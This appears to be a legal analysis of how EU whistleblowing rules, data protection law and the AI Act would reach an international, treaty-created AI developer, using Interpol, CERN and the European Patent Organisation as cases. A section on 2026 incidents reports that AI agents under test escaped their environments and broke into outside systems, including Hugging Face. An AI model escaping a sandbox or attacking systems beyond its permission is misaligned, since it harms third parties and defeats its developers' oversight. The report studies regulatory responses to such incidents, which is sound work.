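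Whistleblowing is a more serious gap because it concerns outsiders as well as staff. A 2019 EU directive protects workers who report breaches of EU law in many fields, including product safety, nuclear safety and the environment, and lets them report directly to an outside authority. If their employer then takes action against them, it has to prove that it had another reason. A welder employed by an ITER contractor can rely on the French version of these rules against the contractor, but an engineer on ITER's staff who tried to use them in a French court would face the organization's immunity.

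Most large organizations have internal policies against retaliation, but these can be weak when the complaint concerns senior managers. James Wasserstrom, an American official in the UN mission in Kosovo, reported suspected corruption in 2007. UN investigators then searched his home and car, and his job ended. The UN's ethics office found no retaliation. The UN Dispute Tribunal ruled in his favor and awarded him $65,000. In 2014 the UN Appeals Tribunal overturned the judgment, holding that staff could not challenge the ethics office's finding.

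The UN's policy protects some disclosures to outsiders, for instance when they are necessary to avoid a significant threat to public health or safety. But the employee must also show that the internal channels are inadequate, for example because she has good reason to expect retaliation or because the organization has not told her in writing within six months what has happened to her report. Organizations defend such limits by arguing that they hold confidential information from many governments, and that other members would trust them less if staff could freely pass it to the host state. That argument is fair for diplomatic papers, but much weaker for a report that a machine is unsafe.

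The gap would matter more at a treaty-created developer than at most existing organizations. Its engineers might be the first people to learn that a model had failed a safety test or that a manager had removed the result from a report. Outside inspectors could not discover this by inspecting the premises. The staff regulations could let employees report serious dangers directly to a named outside authority and challenge any retaliation before an independent tribunal. The tribunal would need the power to suspend a dismissal quickly, because a judgment several years later would do little to help the engineer and would not help anyone the model had harmed in the meantime.

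## Data protection law and international organizations

International organizations hold personal data on many people besides their own staff. Interpol, the international police organization, keeps records on suspects from around the world, and the European Patent Organisation publishes the names of inventors. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed personal data since May 2018. It refers to international organizations many times but never states whether it binds them.

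The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf, as a payroll company does for an employer.

### Organizations in the text of the GDPR

Article 4(26) of the GDPR defines an international organization as a body governed by public international law, or "any other body" that two or more countries set up by agreement. According to the Geneva Internet Platform's summary of a 2017 discussion, Massimo Marelli, then head of data protection at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), called this definition very broad. Read literally, it could include the German company that runs European XFEL, even though that company has no immunity. Meeting the definition therefore can't be enough to take a body outside the regulation.

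Article 3 applies the GDPR to any controller or processor with an establishment in the EU. It also covers bodies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Neither this article nor the regulation's list of exemptions mentions international organizations. On its face, Article 3 would cover the European Patent Office in Munich.

Chapter V of the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to "a third country or to an international organisation", a third country being one outside the EU. A Munich company sending an employee's file to the European Patent Office in the same city must therefore follow the same chapter as if it were sending the file outside the EU.

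The sender needs one of three grounds for such a transfer. The first is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that the recipient's data protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's. Without one, the sender can use safeguards such as a contract that gives people enforceable rights. If neither is available, the sender can rely on exceptions for particular situations, such as protecting someone's life.

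### Does the GDPR bind an organization directly?

*The GDPR and International Organizations* (Kuner 2020) sets out the arguments for and against the GDPR binding international organizations. Those who think it does not bind them point out that Chapter V groups them with non-EU countries, which have their own law. The EU must also observe international law, and its institutions owe the member states a duty of sincere cooperation. It would be awkward if EU law obliged France to regulate an activity for which France had promised immunity by treaty.

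On the other side, the legislators listed exemptions and could easily have included international organizations. Bodies that call themselves international organizations also vary so much that a blanket exemption would be surprising. The EU's Court of Justice has sometimes given EU fundamental rights, which include data protection, priority over international law.

According to the ICRC, the Commission told a committee in February 2019 that privileges and immunities put international organizations, including those based in the EU, outside the GDPR. Kuner found this reasoning unconvincing because immunity normally prevents enforcement without removing the legal duty. That criticism is right, but the Commission's conclusion could still be correct for other reasons, such as the GDPR's similar treatment of international organizations and third countries.

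The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has moved slightly towards the Commission's view. Its 2021 draft guidelines defined a transfer in a way that implied Article 3 might cover an organization receiving data, as it might a company abroad. The ICRC objected and proposed moving one phrase so that it referred only to recipients in third countries. The EDPB made that change in its final 2023 guidelines. Switzerland avoided this dispute by expressly excluding from its data protection act any data processed by organizations that have immunity from Swiss jurisdiction.

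In practice both readings usually lead to the same result, because the GDPR is enforced by national authorities and courts, and an organization's immunity generally stops them. Kuner called orders from these bodies "hard enforcement". In what he called "soft enforcement", a funder or supplier insists on GDPR standards as a condition of doing business, and an organization can resist only by refusing to deal with that funder or supplier.

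### The UN's objection to indirect regulation

The United Nations' *Impact of European Union Data Protection Law*, a letter to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) dated 6 February 2024, mainly addressed soft enforcement. Miguel de Serpa Soares, the UN's Legal Counsel, wrote it on behalf of the whole UN system. He argued that only the organizations' internal rules may govern how they handle data, and that the EU may not impose its law on them "directly or indirectly".

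The member states make those internal rules together, so separate EU legislation would give a minority of them extra influence. UN lawyers had raised a similar concern about host-state courts in 1980. De Serpa Soares also treated all data the UN processes as its archives and property, wherever the data are and whoever holds them. On that view, the 1946 convention protects the data even from legislation. Finally, Article 103 of the Charter gives obligations under the Charter priority over those in other treaties, including the EU's.

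According to the letter, the EU had already accepted that its data protection law does not apply directly to UN organizations. But companies and other partners still pressed the UN to follow it, believing that EU law required them to do so. De Serpa Soares feared that this pressure would grow if the Commission adopted standard contract clauses for data transfers to international organizations. A draft of these clauses required the parties to interpret them in line with the GDPR, placed the contract under national law and let individuals enforce rights against the organization. He asked the EDPB to issue guidelines assuring partners that they could lawfully send data to the UN.

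EDPB chair Talus (2024) replied on 23 May that anyone subject to EU law who transfers personal data to an international organization must comply with the transfer rules. Those rules protect a fundamental right, which would mean little if senders could avoid the rules by choosing an immune recipient. Talus pointed out that existing guidance already made allowances for organizations, such as accepting oversight and redress from bodies other than national authorities and courts. The Commission had begun drafting the clauses at organizations' own request, the draft was at an early stage, and no organization would have to use the clauses.

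Talus had a good answer to the claim that the EU was regulating the UN. A company in Dublin is subject to Irish and EU law, and contracting with the UN does not make it immune. But the assurance that the clauses were optional did not address the practical problem that, if every large supplier in Europe insisted on them, the UN could refuse only by finding suppliers elsewhere.

The UN's argument from property is strong against an authority that tries to open UN files on a supplier's server, but weaker against general duties on the supplier, such as encrypting data or reporting a leak. Those duties protect the UN's files and seem unlikely to interfere with its work. The UN's argument from Article 103 of the UN Charter is also less decisive than it looks, because the Court of Justice held in *Kadi* (2008) that even EU measures carrying out Security Council sanctions must respect fundamental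 rights. The EU is not a party to the 1946 convention, although its member states are.

### How the law reaches an organization through its supplier

Suppose an international organization in Geneva stores its staff medical records with a cloud company in Dublin. The organization is the controller and the company is its processor. Because the company is established in the EU, the GDPR applies to its handling of the records, even if none of the staff live in the EU. The company must, for example, keep the records secure and tell the organization about any breach.

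The harder problem arises when the organization wants its records back. The EDPB's 2021 draft guidelines treated a similar case, in which a company outside the EU sends customer data to an EU processor and the processor returns them after processing, as a transfer under Chapter V. The return counts as a transfer because the processor is subject to the GDPR, it makes the data available to a controller, and that controller is outside the EU. An international organization meets the last condition even if it is located in the EU.

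The cloud company therefore needs a legal ground under the GDPR for sending the organization its own records. Without an adequacy decision, the company will probably ask for contract clauses on data protection. The organization may refuse, fearing that a court could treat its signature as a waiver of immunity. The Irish data protection authority cannot easily act against the organization, but it can order the company to suspend the transfers, even if the organization believes the GDPR does not apply. It can also fine the company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

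The organization can argue that the records remain inviolable in Dublin and that Ireland must not obstruct their return. Marelli thought such disputes would need case-by-case analysis of the organization's immunities, the inviolability of the data and the processor's own duties under national law. That is probably right, but procurement officers have to sign contracts before a court settles the matter.

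An EU processor can return data to a company in Singapore more easily than to an international organization. Since 2021 the European Commission has had standard clauses for returning data to a business abroad. According to ODO 24's *GDPR questions and answers*, a Polish consultancy's summary of Commission guidance, transfers to international organizations need other instruments, such as tailored agreements or administrative arrangements approved by a supervisory authority. The Commission was drafting clauses to fill this gap for service providers that send data to these organizations, but it does not appear to have adopted them by late 2026.

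Only public bodies can make administrative arrangements with each other, so the Dublin company cannot use one. Kuner (2020), in *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 2/2020*, also found the rules on such arrangements hard to follow. Under the GDPR, the arrangements should give people enforceable rights, even though they need not be legally binding.

The EU's own institutions have made more progress. They follow a separate regulation with similar transfer rules, overseen by the European Data Protection Supervisor. The Supervisor adopted a model arrangement for these institutions' transfers to international organizations (EDPS, 2024), although the UN had strongly objected to an earlier version. The UN complained that the earlier version restricted what organizations could do with the data after receiving it, and that its oversight provisions conflicted with the principle that only the UN's own auditors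 may audit the UN.

The European Medicines Agency needed to send data to a Council of Europe directorate that works on the quality of medicines. In July 2024, the Supervisor told the agency that its draft contract clauses needed revision and recommended the model arrangement instead (EDPS, 2026). The Supervisor authorised an arrangement in May 2026, 22 months later. That is slow for two European public bodies, especially as the Council of Europe already had its own data protection regulations.

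An organization can avoid some of these problems by keeping its data on its own servers or using a supplier outside the EU. The transfer rules also do not apply when people give their data directly to an organization, because no controller or processor is sending the data. A treaty-created developer that bought a dataset from a German company would receive a transfer. If it collected text from public websites itself, there might be no transfer, and the argument over whether the GDPR binds organizations directly would matter much more.

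### Interpol: an independent commission in place of the French regulator

Interpol faced a version of this problem long before the GDPR. In January 1978 France passed a law on computers and personal data and created a national authority, the CNIL, to supervise it. Interpol had its headquarters at Saint-Cloud, near Paris, and was planning to computerise its files.

Interpol argued that the information belonged to the countries whose police had sent it. Those countries might stop sharing information if a French authority could examine it or disclose it to the people it was about. France had a legitimate concern too, because a mistake in a police file can lead to someone's arrest, and Interpol's files were on French territory.

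France and Interpol settled the matter in a new headquarters agreement, signed in November 1982 and in force from February 1984. France accepted that Interpol's archives were inviolable and that the CNIL would not supervise them. In return, Interpol accepted an independent commission to check that it handled personal information properly. The commission had five members. France appointed one and Interpol another, and those two chose the chair. The other two were a member of Interpol's Executive Committee and a computer expert.

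This was a sensible compromise. France gave up supervision by its own regulator but kept a say in choosing the supervisors, and other countries' police could be confident that no French official would open their files alone. If France had simply granted immunity in 1982, people would have had no independent body to turn to.

France's role ended with a revised headquarters agreement of 2008, which left Interpol's own constitution to govern the commission. Interpol's General Assembly now elects the commission's members. However, the commission gained powers under a statute that took effect in March 2017. One of its chambers now decides individual requests to see, correct or delete data, and the chamber's decisions bind Interpol. People cannot appeal to a court, although the chamber can reconsider a decision if important new facts emerge.

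Courts have considered whether this remedy exists when deciding on immunity. In a case described at the Geneva discussion, a French citizen challenged Interpol's data protection arrangements. The French court recognised Interpol's immunity but decided it first had to check whether Interpol offered an effective remedy, much as the Strasbourg court did in *Waite and Kennedy*. If a court found the remedy inadequate and heard the case itself, it would have to choose between Interpol's rules and national law.

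In 2019 a German court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Interpol protects data adequately by EU standards. The Court of Justice declined to answer in its 2021 ruling, so Interpol's system has not been examined in the way the Patent Organisation's later was.

### CERN's own data rules

CERN wrote its data-protection rules without a comparable confrontation with a host state. In 2017 David Foster, its head of data privacy, said the organization was still working out what data it had. His office was mapping CERN's systems and deciding questions such as whether an IP address, the number that identifies a device on a network, always counts as personal data. CERN held middle managers accountable for the data in their departments, but first had to make them aware of it.

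CERN's Operational Circular No. 11, in force since January 2019, sets binding internal rules on data protection. It gives people rights similar to those in the GDPR, such as the rights to see their data and have mistakes corrected. CERN's Office of Data Privacy advises its departments, and an internal body handles complaints.

Under the circular, a physicist who wants CERN to correct a file can rely on the same rules whether her office is in Switzerland or France, so it matters much less which national law applies. Without the circular, she would face a Swiss act that exempts CERN and an EU regulation whose application to CERN is uncertain.

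CERN's arrangement gives outsiders less protection than staff. An employee with a data complaint can eventually go to the ILO tribunal, but many of the roughly 10,000 people on the site at any time are visiting scientists or contractors' workers, who cannot. If the complaints body rejected a visitor's request to delete camera footage, she could seek an independent decision through arbitration under CERN's agreement with Switzerland. Unless CERN paid, the cost would be out of proportion to a dispute over a few minutes of video.

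CERN's data rules also lack outside recognition. French and Swiss authorities examine its radiation rules for equivalence, but that procedure does not cover its data rules.

### The first adequacy decision for an organization

On 15 July 2025 the European Commission found that the European Patent Organisation protects personal data adequately. *Joint statement by Michael McGrath and António Campinos* (2025), from the EU commissioner responsible and the Patent Office's president, describes this as the first such decision for any international organization. The Office receives almost 200,000 patent applications a year, so it handles a great deal of personal data from companies, inventors and national patent offices. EU bodies can now send it such data without adding safeguards. The EEA Joint Committee's *Decyzja Wspólnego Komitetu EOG nr 41/2026* (2026) added the Commission's decision to the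 EEA Agreement, which extends much of EU law to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1382* (European Commission, 2025) solves the Dublin problem for this one organization. It mentions that the Office has several processors in the EU that send data to it. They can now do so without asking the Office to sign transfer clauses.

#### What the Commission tested

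The legal test is "essential equivalence", which does not require identical rules. The Commission examined the organization's definitions, its principles for using data, the rights of individuals, limits on passing data to others, supervision, remedies and government access to data. It assessed how these worked together rather than checking compliance with each article of the GDPR.

In June 2021, the Patent Organisation adopted data protection rules modelled closely on the EU's, with the same definitions of personal data and processing. Some differences follow from its task. For example, an inventor cannot use the data protection rules to correct a mistake in a patent application, because the application is part of an official procedure. The EDPB's *Opinion 07/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025) accepted such limits as necessary and proportionate.

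The recognition is mutual. The European Patent Office (EPO) says it had already found, under its own rules, that EU law gives essentially equivalent protection.

One sentence in the decision preserves the direct application of the GDPR to "such entities" where Article 3 covers them. It is unclear whether this includes the Patent Organisation, which reopens the question of whether the GDPR applies to it directly. The Commission uses almost the same sentence in decisions about countries, where it refers to companies, so it is probably standard wording and not a change of position.

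#### Supervision without a national authority

A data protection officer and a data protection board supervise the Office. The officer carries out audits and investigations, with access to all relevant premises and data, and conducted three audits in 2023 and four in 2024. The board consists of three outside experts, none of whom may have worked for the Office in the previous ten years.

The president appoints both the officer and the board members, but safeguards limit this influence. The Office may not penalise the officer for doing the job, must consult the board before dismissing the officer, and can remove a board member only for serious cause. However, board members serve renewable three-year terms, so a member who wants another term has some reason to avoid displeasing the president.

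If an audit finds a breach, the officer proposes remedies, which bind the Office once the board approves them. The president made such remedies binding in a decision of July 2024, eight months before the Commission proposed to recognise the system, so the prospect of recognition may have encouraged the change. A later president might be able to reverse the decision, which is presumably why the EDPB wanted the Commission to watch it in particular.

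#### Redress without a national court

| Step | Who decides | Time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Request for review | The head of the unit that handled the data, after consulting the data protection officer | The person has three months to file; the unit normally has one month to answer and can take two more |
| Complaint | The president, after an opinion from the data protection board | The person has three months to file; in urgent cases the board has two months to give its opinion |
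| Independent ruling | The ILO tribunal for staff, or an arbitrator for everyone else | Outsiders have three months to request arbitration; the appointment of the arbitrator can take another three |

Suppose the Office mistakenly publishes a patent agent's bank details and refuses to compensate her. Because she is not on its staff, she can ask for arbitration after the first two steps. The Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration chooses an arbitrator who knows data protection law and has never worked for the Office or for her. The arbitrator sits in The Hague, applies the organization's own rules and international law, and issues a binding award. The Office pays the arbitrator's fees, but she normally pays her own lawyer.

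This last step is the strongest justification for the decision, because the president has no say in choosing the arbitrator. But it is private, so other people may not learn how an arbitrator interpreted the rules. The process could also easily take more than a year, which is a long time if the harm is continuing.

#### The EDPB's reservations

The EDPB supported the project but had doubts about how complaints are handled. The data protection board can recommend deletion or compensation, but the president, who heads the Office that the complaint is about, may reject its advice by giving written reasons. EU case law expects a supervisor to have binding powers, so the EDPB asked the Commission to ensure that the board had them. Under the final decision, the president still has the last word at this stage. The Commission evidently thought that arbitration and the ILO tribunal made up for this.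 That view is defensible, but it means the person concerned has to start another case.

The EDPB was also concerned about data that the Patent Organisation passes on to its members' authorities. Some of the organisation's 39 member states, such as Türkiye and Serbia, are outside the EU and the wider European Economic Area. The organisation's rules for these transfers did not expressly require the authorities to maintain the same level of protection. The Commission replied that the requirement applies, citing an explanatory note from the data protection officer about a "general principle of adequate protection". The EDPB had read that note and found no specific statement on this point, so the note gives the Commission's answer little support.

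Requests from police and intelligence services pose a related problem, because Article 20 of the organization's protocol requires it to cooperate with its members' authorities, while its immunity allows it to refuse them. The Commission's decision lets the president assess each request and reject it if necessary, under the supervision of the members' representatives in the Administrative Council. According to the EDPB, the Office had never received a request for law enforcement or national security purposes, so this process is untested.

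The arbitration procedure, or at least its description, also changed between the EDPB's assessment and the final decision. The EDPB was satisfied that an arbitrator could impose sanctions where appropriate, but it relied on the rules of the European Court of Arbitration, and the final decision uses a different body. The decision describes compensation in some detail but does not explain what sanctions an arbitrator could impose.

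#### Review and withdrawal

The Commission must monitor the system continuously and review it at least every four years, so the first review is due by July 2029. It will meet the Office, the data protection officer and the board, and members of the EDPB may attend. The Commission should then submit a public report to the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

If protection deteriorates, the Commission can set a deadline for improvements and then suspend, limit or repeal its decision. In urgent cases it can act immediately. It can also do so if the organization withholds the information needed for a review. This gives the Commission leverage without affecting the organization's immunity. It cannot fine the Office, but it can make every EU company that sends data there find another legal ground for the transfer, and the Office's applicants and suppliers would soon complain.

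National data protection authorities cannot override the decision. An authority that doubts it, perhaps after a complaint, can go to a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice. Such challenges can succeed, as they did in 2015 and 2020, when the Court struck down the Commission's adequacy decisions on transfers to the United States.

Other organizations could follow the same route, but the Patent Organisation was an unusually easy first case. All 27 EU states belong to it, most of its work is in Europe, and it had largely copied the EU's rules. An organization with members around the world would have to let the Commission judge its internal rules and keep reviewing them. Judging by its letter, the UN would almost certainly regard this as another form of indirect regulation.

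## Would the EU AI Act cover a treaty-created developer?

The EU AI Act would almost certainly cover an international organization that licensed an advanced model to companies in the EU, but probably not one that trained a model in France and only experimented on it. Cases between these two are harder, because coverage depends mainly on what a developer does with its model, and much less on what kind of body the developer is or where its computers are.

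The Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks. An AI system, which is what people use, combines one or more models with an interface, other software and often access to outside tools. The Act's duties on large-scale risks apply to models, but several of its rules on scope mention only systems.

### An international organization as a provider

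Most of the relevant duties fall on providers. Article 3(3) defines a provider as "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed. To qualify, it must also place the system or model on the market, or put the system into service, under its own name, whether or not it charges for it.

An international organization has its own legal personality, so it is probably a "legal person". If not, "other body" is wide enough to include it. The definition does not require a profit motive. The developer does not have to be in the EU either, because the Act also covers foreign providers that supply the EU market.

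An organization that trains a model, however large, becomes a provider only if it also releases the model or puts a system into service. Most of the disagreement is about when a developer has done that.

### The exemption for police and judicial cooperation

Article 2(4) exempts international organizations and non-EU public authorities when they use AI systems to cooperate with the EU or its members on law enforcement or justice, provided they adequately safeguard fundamental rights. The paragraph describes these organizations as "falling within the scope" of the Act, which suggests that the Act covers international organizations doing other things. If they were all outside it already, there would be no reason to exempt them or to attach a condition.

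Another reading is that the drafters were thinking only about police cooperation and left the position of international organizations to international law. Article 2(4) does not mention immunity. On this view, "falling within the scope" refers to whichever organizations the EU can lawfully regulate, and the paragraph does not settle which those are. Veber notes that the EU's data protection authorities took a similar line on the GDPR, saying that it applies without prejudice to immunities under international law.

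The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because immunity usually prevents enforcement of a legal duty without removing the duty. Veber mostly keeps to that distinction, but at one point writes that the immunities of UN agencies "foreclose the application" of the EU rules, a stronger claim that needs more support. The better view is that the Act applies to an international organization that meets the Act's ordinary tests, unless a treaty binding on the EU or its member states displaces it.

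The exemption would be of little use to an AI developer, because it covers organizations that use AI systems in this kind of cooperation. Veber thinks the drafters had Europol in mind, and Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, also list Interpol and Eurojust. Interpol is the better example, because Europol and Eurojust are EU agencies. Constantino and van der Linden consider it unclear whether a supplier to such an organization would share the exemption. The wording suggests it would not, so a developer that supplied a model to Interpol would probably still have a provider's duties.

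### Military and national security work

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also preserves member states' powers over national security, whatever type of body they entrust with the work. If EU governments founded a developer by treaty and gave it only defence work, these provisions could exempt its systems from the Act.

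The "exclusively" condition is hard for a general-purpose model to meet. Under recital 24, a military system comes within the Act if someone uses it for civilian, humanitarian or law-enforcement purposes, even temporarily. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, which help with interpretation but cannot override the articles.) A system that plans supply routes for an army and also answers patients' questions for a health ministry would not qualify for the exemption.

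Founders could still be tempted to stretch the Act's national security exclusion, because governments do not share a definition of the term. According to the Centre for Future Generations (2026), Europol, French intelligence and German state police forces all use a platform from the data company Palantir, and the Act does not apply when such agencies invoke national security.

The exclusion for military use mentions systems but not models. Read literally, it would not exempt a developer that gave an army only a model's weights. A court would probably exempt the developer anyway, since it would be odd to regulate the model but not the military system built around it.

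### Research and testing before release

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models that a developer makes and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on any model or system before it goes on the market or into service. A purely scientific model can therefore stay outside the Act while researchers use it, but an ordinary commercial model loses its exclusion at release.

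The scientific research exclusion in Article 2(6) depends on the purpose of the particular model or system, so a founding treaty that called the developer a scientific organization would not be enough. If the developer's biologists used its general-purpose model to study proteins, it would still be hard to argue that the developer had made the model specifically for science. Under recital 25, systems not made specifically for science remain subject to the Act even when people use them for research.

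The Act does not define scientific research, but recital 25 distinguishes it from research aimed at a product. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) looked for guidance in the EU's chemicals law, which makes a similar distinction. Under that law, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes developing a substance further or improving its production. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study it would count as scientific research, while making a training process more efficient would count as product research.

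The scale part of this analogy works badly for big science. Pistillo acknowledges that the Large Hadron Collider is a large-scale scientific project, and that the GDPR's broad description of scientific research has no size limit. Purpose is a better test, but it doesn't always separate research from product development. A researcher might discover a new way for models to learn and publish it as science, and the same organization might then build its next product on it.

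Stakeholders have asked for clearer guidance on both research exclusions, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, but the Commission does not appear to have published any as of early December 2026.

### Arguments over internal deployment

A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. A Californian law, Senate Bill 53, expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. The EU Act does not mention internal use, so Pistillo weighed the arguments on both sides and concluded that the Act generally covers it, but called the question open.

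The best argument for covering internal systems is the definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A developer that gives its engineers in France an AI coding assistant seems to have put that system into service. The Act also applies to bodies in the EU that use AI systems under their own authority, and to foreign bodies whose systems produce output used in the EU.

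Those last two rules would matter on a site like CERN's. Suppose the model runs on servers on the French side and a researcher uses it from the Swiss side. It is unclear whether that counts as use "in the Union", but if she sends the results to colleagues in France, the rule on output would probably apply.

Even if the Act covers an internal system such as a coding assistant, few duties would follow, because such a system would normally fall outside the Act's high-risk categories. The main argument against covering internal deployment is that the duties on catastrophic risks apply only once a developer has placed a general-purpose model on the market, and the Act has no equivalent rule for putting a model into service.

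Pistillo answers this with recital 97, under which a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Most internal use would qualify, since a model usually needs software and tools around it to do useful work. Pistillo adds that any other result would be perverse, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

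This is a good argument, but the same recital contains an exception that Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. A developer has no model duties when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The exception could help an international organization that sells nothing, though it would not help a company whose internal model builds the next product it will sell.

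Pistillo also treats recitals a little inconsistently. Recital 109 suggests that using a model for science is enough to avoid the model duties, and Pistillo rejects this because a recital cannot depart from an article. A developer's lawyer could make the same objection to recital 97, since the Act's definition of market placement requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity". The Commission would reply that recital 97 only explains the definition. Its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models list use for "internal processes" as an example of market placement, so its position is closer to Pistillo's.

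### The agents that escaped from tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and broken into three organizations' systems. Both incidents began as testing, which Article 2(8) appears to exclude from the Act, but they harmed outsiders.

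The Commission told MLex (2026) in September that internal use, such as this testing, might count as market placement and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was not enough for legal certainty.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relates that an unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase". But the official thought the Act became enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market, and the Commission compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, replied that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing.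 He thought it a stretch to say that a developer had put an escaped agent into service.

Scannell is right about the ordinary meaning of those words. OpenAI did not supply an agent to Hugging Face, because the agent got there by escaping. The Commission has another argument, since the exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act's provisions on such testing, which the 2026 amendments extended to more products, concern trials that a developer plans with safeguards, so they do not fit an accidental escape well.

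The Commission has a stronger case if a company was already using the model for its own work. Under recital 97, that use could count as market placement, and the exception for purely internal processes would not apply once the model had affected the rights of people outside the company. If the company later released the model, the Commission could also argue that the duty to assess risks covers the model's whole life, including its development. This is consistent with *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

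Neither argument would work for a model that its developer had only ever tested. Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, warned against any reading of the Act that creates a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes. That risk is a good reason to amend the Act, but a weaker reason to reinterpret its current wording.

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies to its information requests. It could open formal investigations in December or January.

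### The duties of a provider

If the Act applies, the developer's duties depend on how capable the model is. A general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if its most advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes this when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which a developer of advanced models would expect to exceed.

| Duty | Models it covers |
|---|---|
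| Keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models | All general-purpose models |
| Give information to businesses that build systems on the model | All general-purpose models |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | All general-purpose models |
| Publish a summary of the training content | All general-purpose models |
| Notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold | Models with systemic risk |
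| Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Models with systemic risk |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Models with systemic risk |
| Report serious incidents | Models with systemic risk |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack | Models with systemic risk |

Releasing the weights under an open-source licence removes some of the duties for all general-purpose models, but not if the model has systemic risk.

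A voluntary code of practice sets out in more detail how developers can comply. According to Pistillo, signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and to proceed with development or use only if the risks are acceptable. They also treat the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. When they report on a model, they describe any use of it to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

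#### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the Act in a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The regulation postponed duties for high-risk systems, but enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models still began on 2 August.

The amendments do not appear to have changed how the Act treats international organizations, research or testing before release. The agreed text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains changes to definitions, prohibited practices and supervision, but mentions none to these exclusions. Lawyers were also still arguing about the testing exclusion in September and October, after the amendments had taken effect.

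Two of the changes would affect a developer that supplied finished systems as well as models. One prohibits systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaches this ban if it intends its system to produce such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Developing the technical capability remains lawful, so the ban would not stop the organization from training an image model for research.

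The amendments also changed supervision. The AI Office has exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and this now extends to providers within the same corporate group. If the developer built an assistant on its own model, it would therefore mostly deal with the AI Office instead of a national authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor remains responsible for systems that EU bodies supply or use, so it could supervise the developer's systems if the founders made the developer an EU agency instead of a separate international organization.

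### Four cases

#### A model trained in France and never used outside experiments

Suppose the organization trains a very large model in a French data centre, and its researchers use the model only in closed experiments to study its behaviour.

The Act would not apply, because training in France neither places the model on the market nor puts a system into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 2(8) leads to the same result, so the organization would not need to prove that its work was purely scientific. None of the duties in the table would apply, even if the model were more capable than any on the market.

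This conclusion holds only as long as the organization limits itself to experiments. If researchers started relying on the model to write their code, the organization would be using it internally. A planned trial with members of the public might count as real-world testing, which Article 2(8) does not exempt. If the model escaped by accident, the Commission would probably claim that the Act applied, but the organization would have the better argument under the current text.

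#### A model used internally to automate the developer's research

In this case, the organization builds the model into a system that designs experiments, writes code and helps train the next model. Only its own staff in France use the system.

The organization has put a system into service for its own use in the EU, so whether the Act applies depends on what it does with the research. If it plans to supply the next model to governments or companies, the Act probably covers the internal model. The system helps make a product for others, and a system that does much of the research is hard to call inessential to that product. The scientific exclusion would not exempt the model, because improving a model for release is product research.

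All the duties in the table would then apply to the internal model, including incident reports and protection against theft. If the organization had signed the code of practice, it would also have to test whether the model could automate AI research and report on how it was using the model for that purpose.

If the organization never supplied a model to anyone, it would probably have none of these duties, because its work would be purely internal and recital 97 would exempt it as long as nobody's rights were affected. It might also qualify for the scientific exclusion if it had built both the model and the system specifically for research. This result is uncomfortable because a system that trains its successors could be dangerous even if the organization never intended to release any of them. The Commission might argue that such a danger already affects people's rights, but that would be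 a strained reading, since the exception seems to concern actual effects.

#### A model supplied free to member governments

The organization now gives its members an AI assistant for their ministries, and some of those members are EU states.

The Act covers products supplied free of charge, so the lack of a price makes no difference. But its definition of market placement requires a commercial activity, and the organization could argue that it was not engaged in one. Under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, non-profit bodies can carry out commercial activities, depending on how regularly they supply a product, what the product is and what they intend. Supplying and updating an assistant for twenty governments looks much more like a commercial activity than giving one university a single copy.

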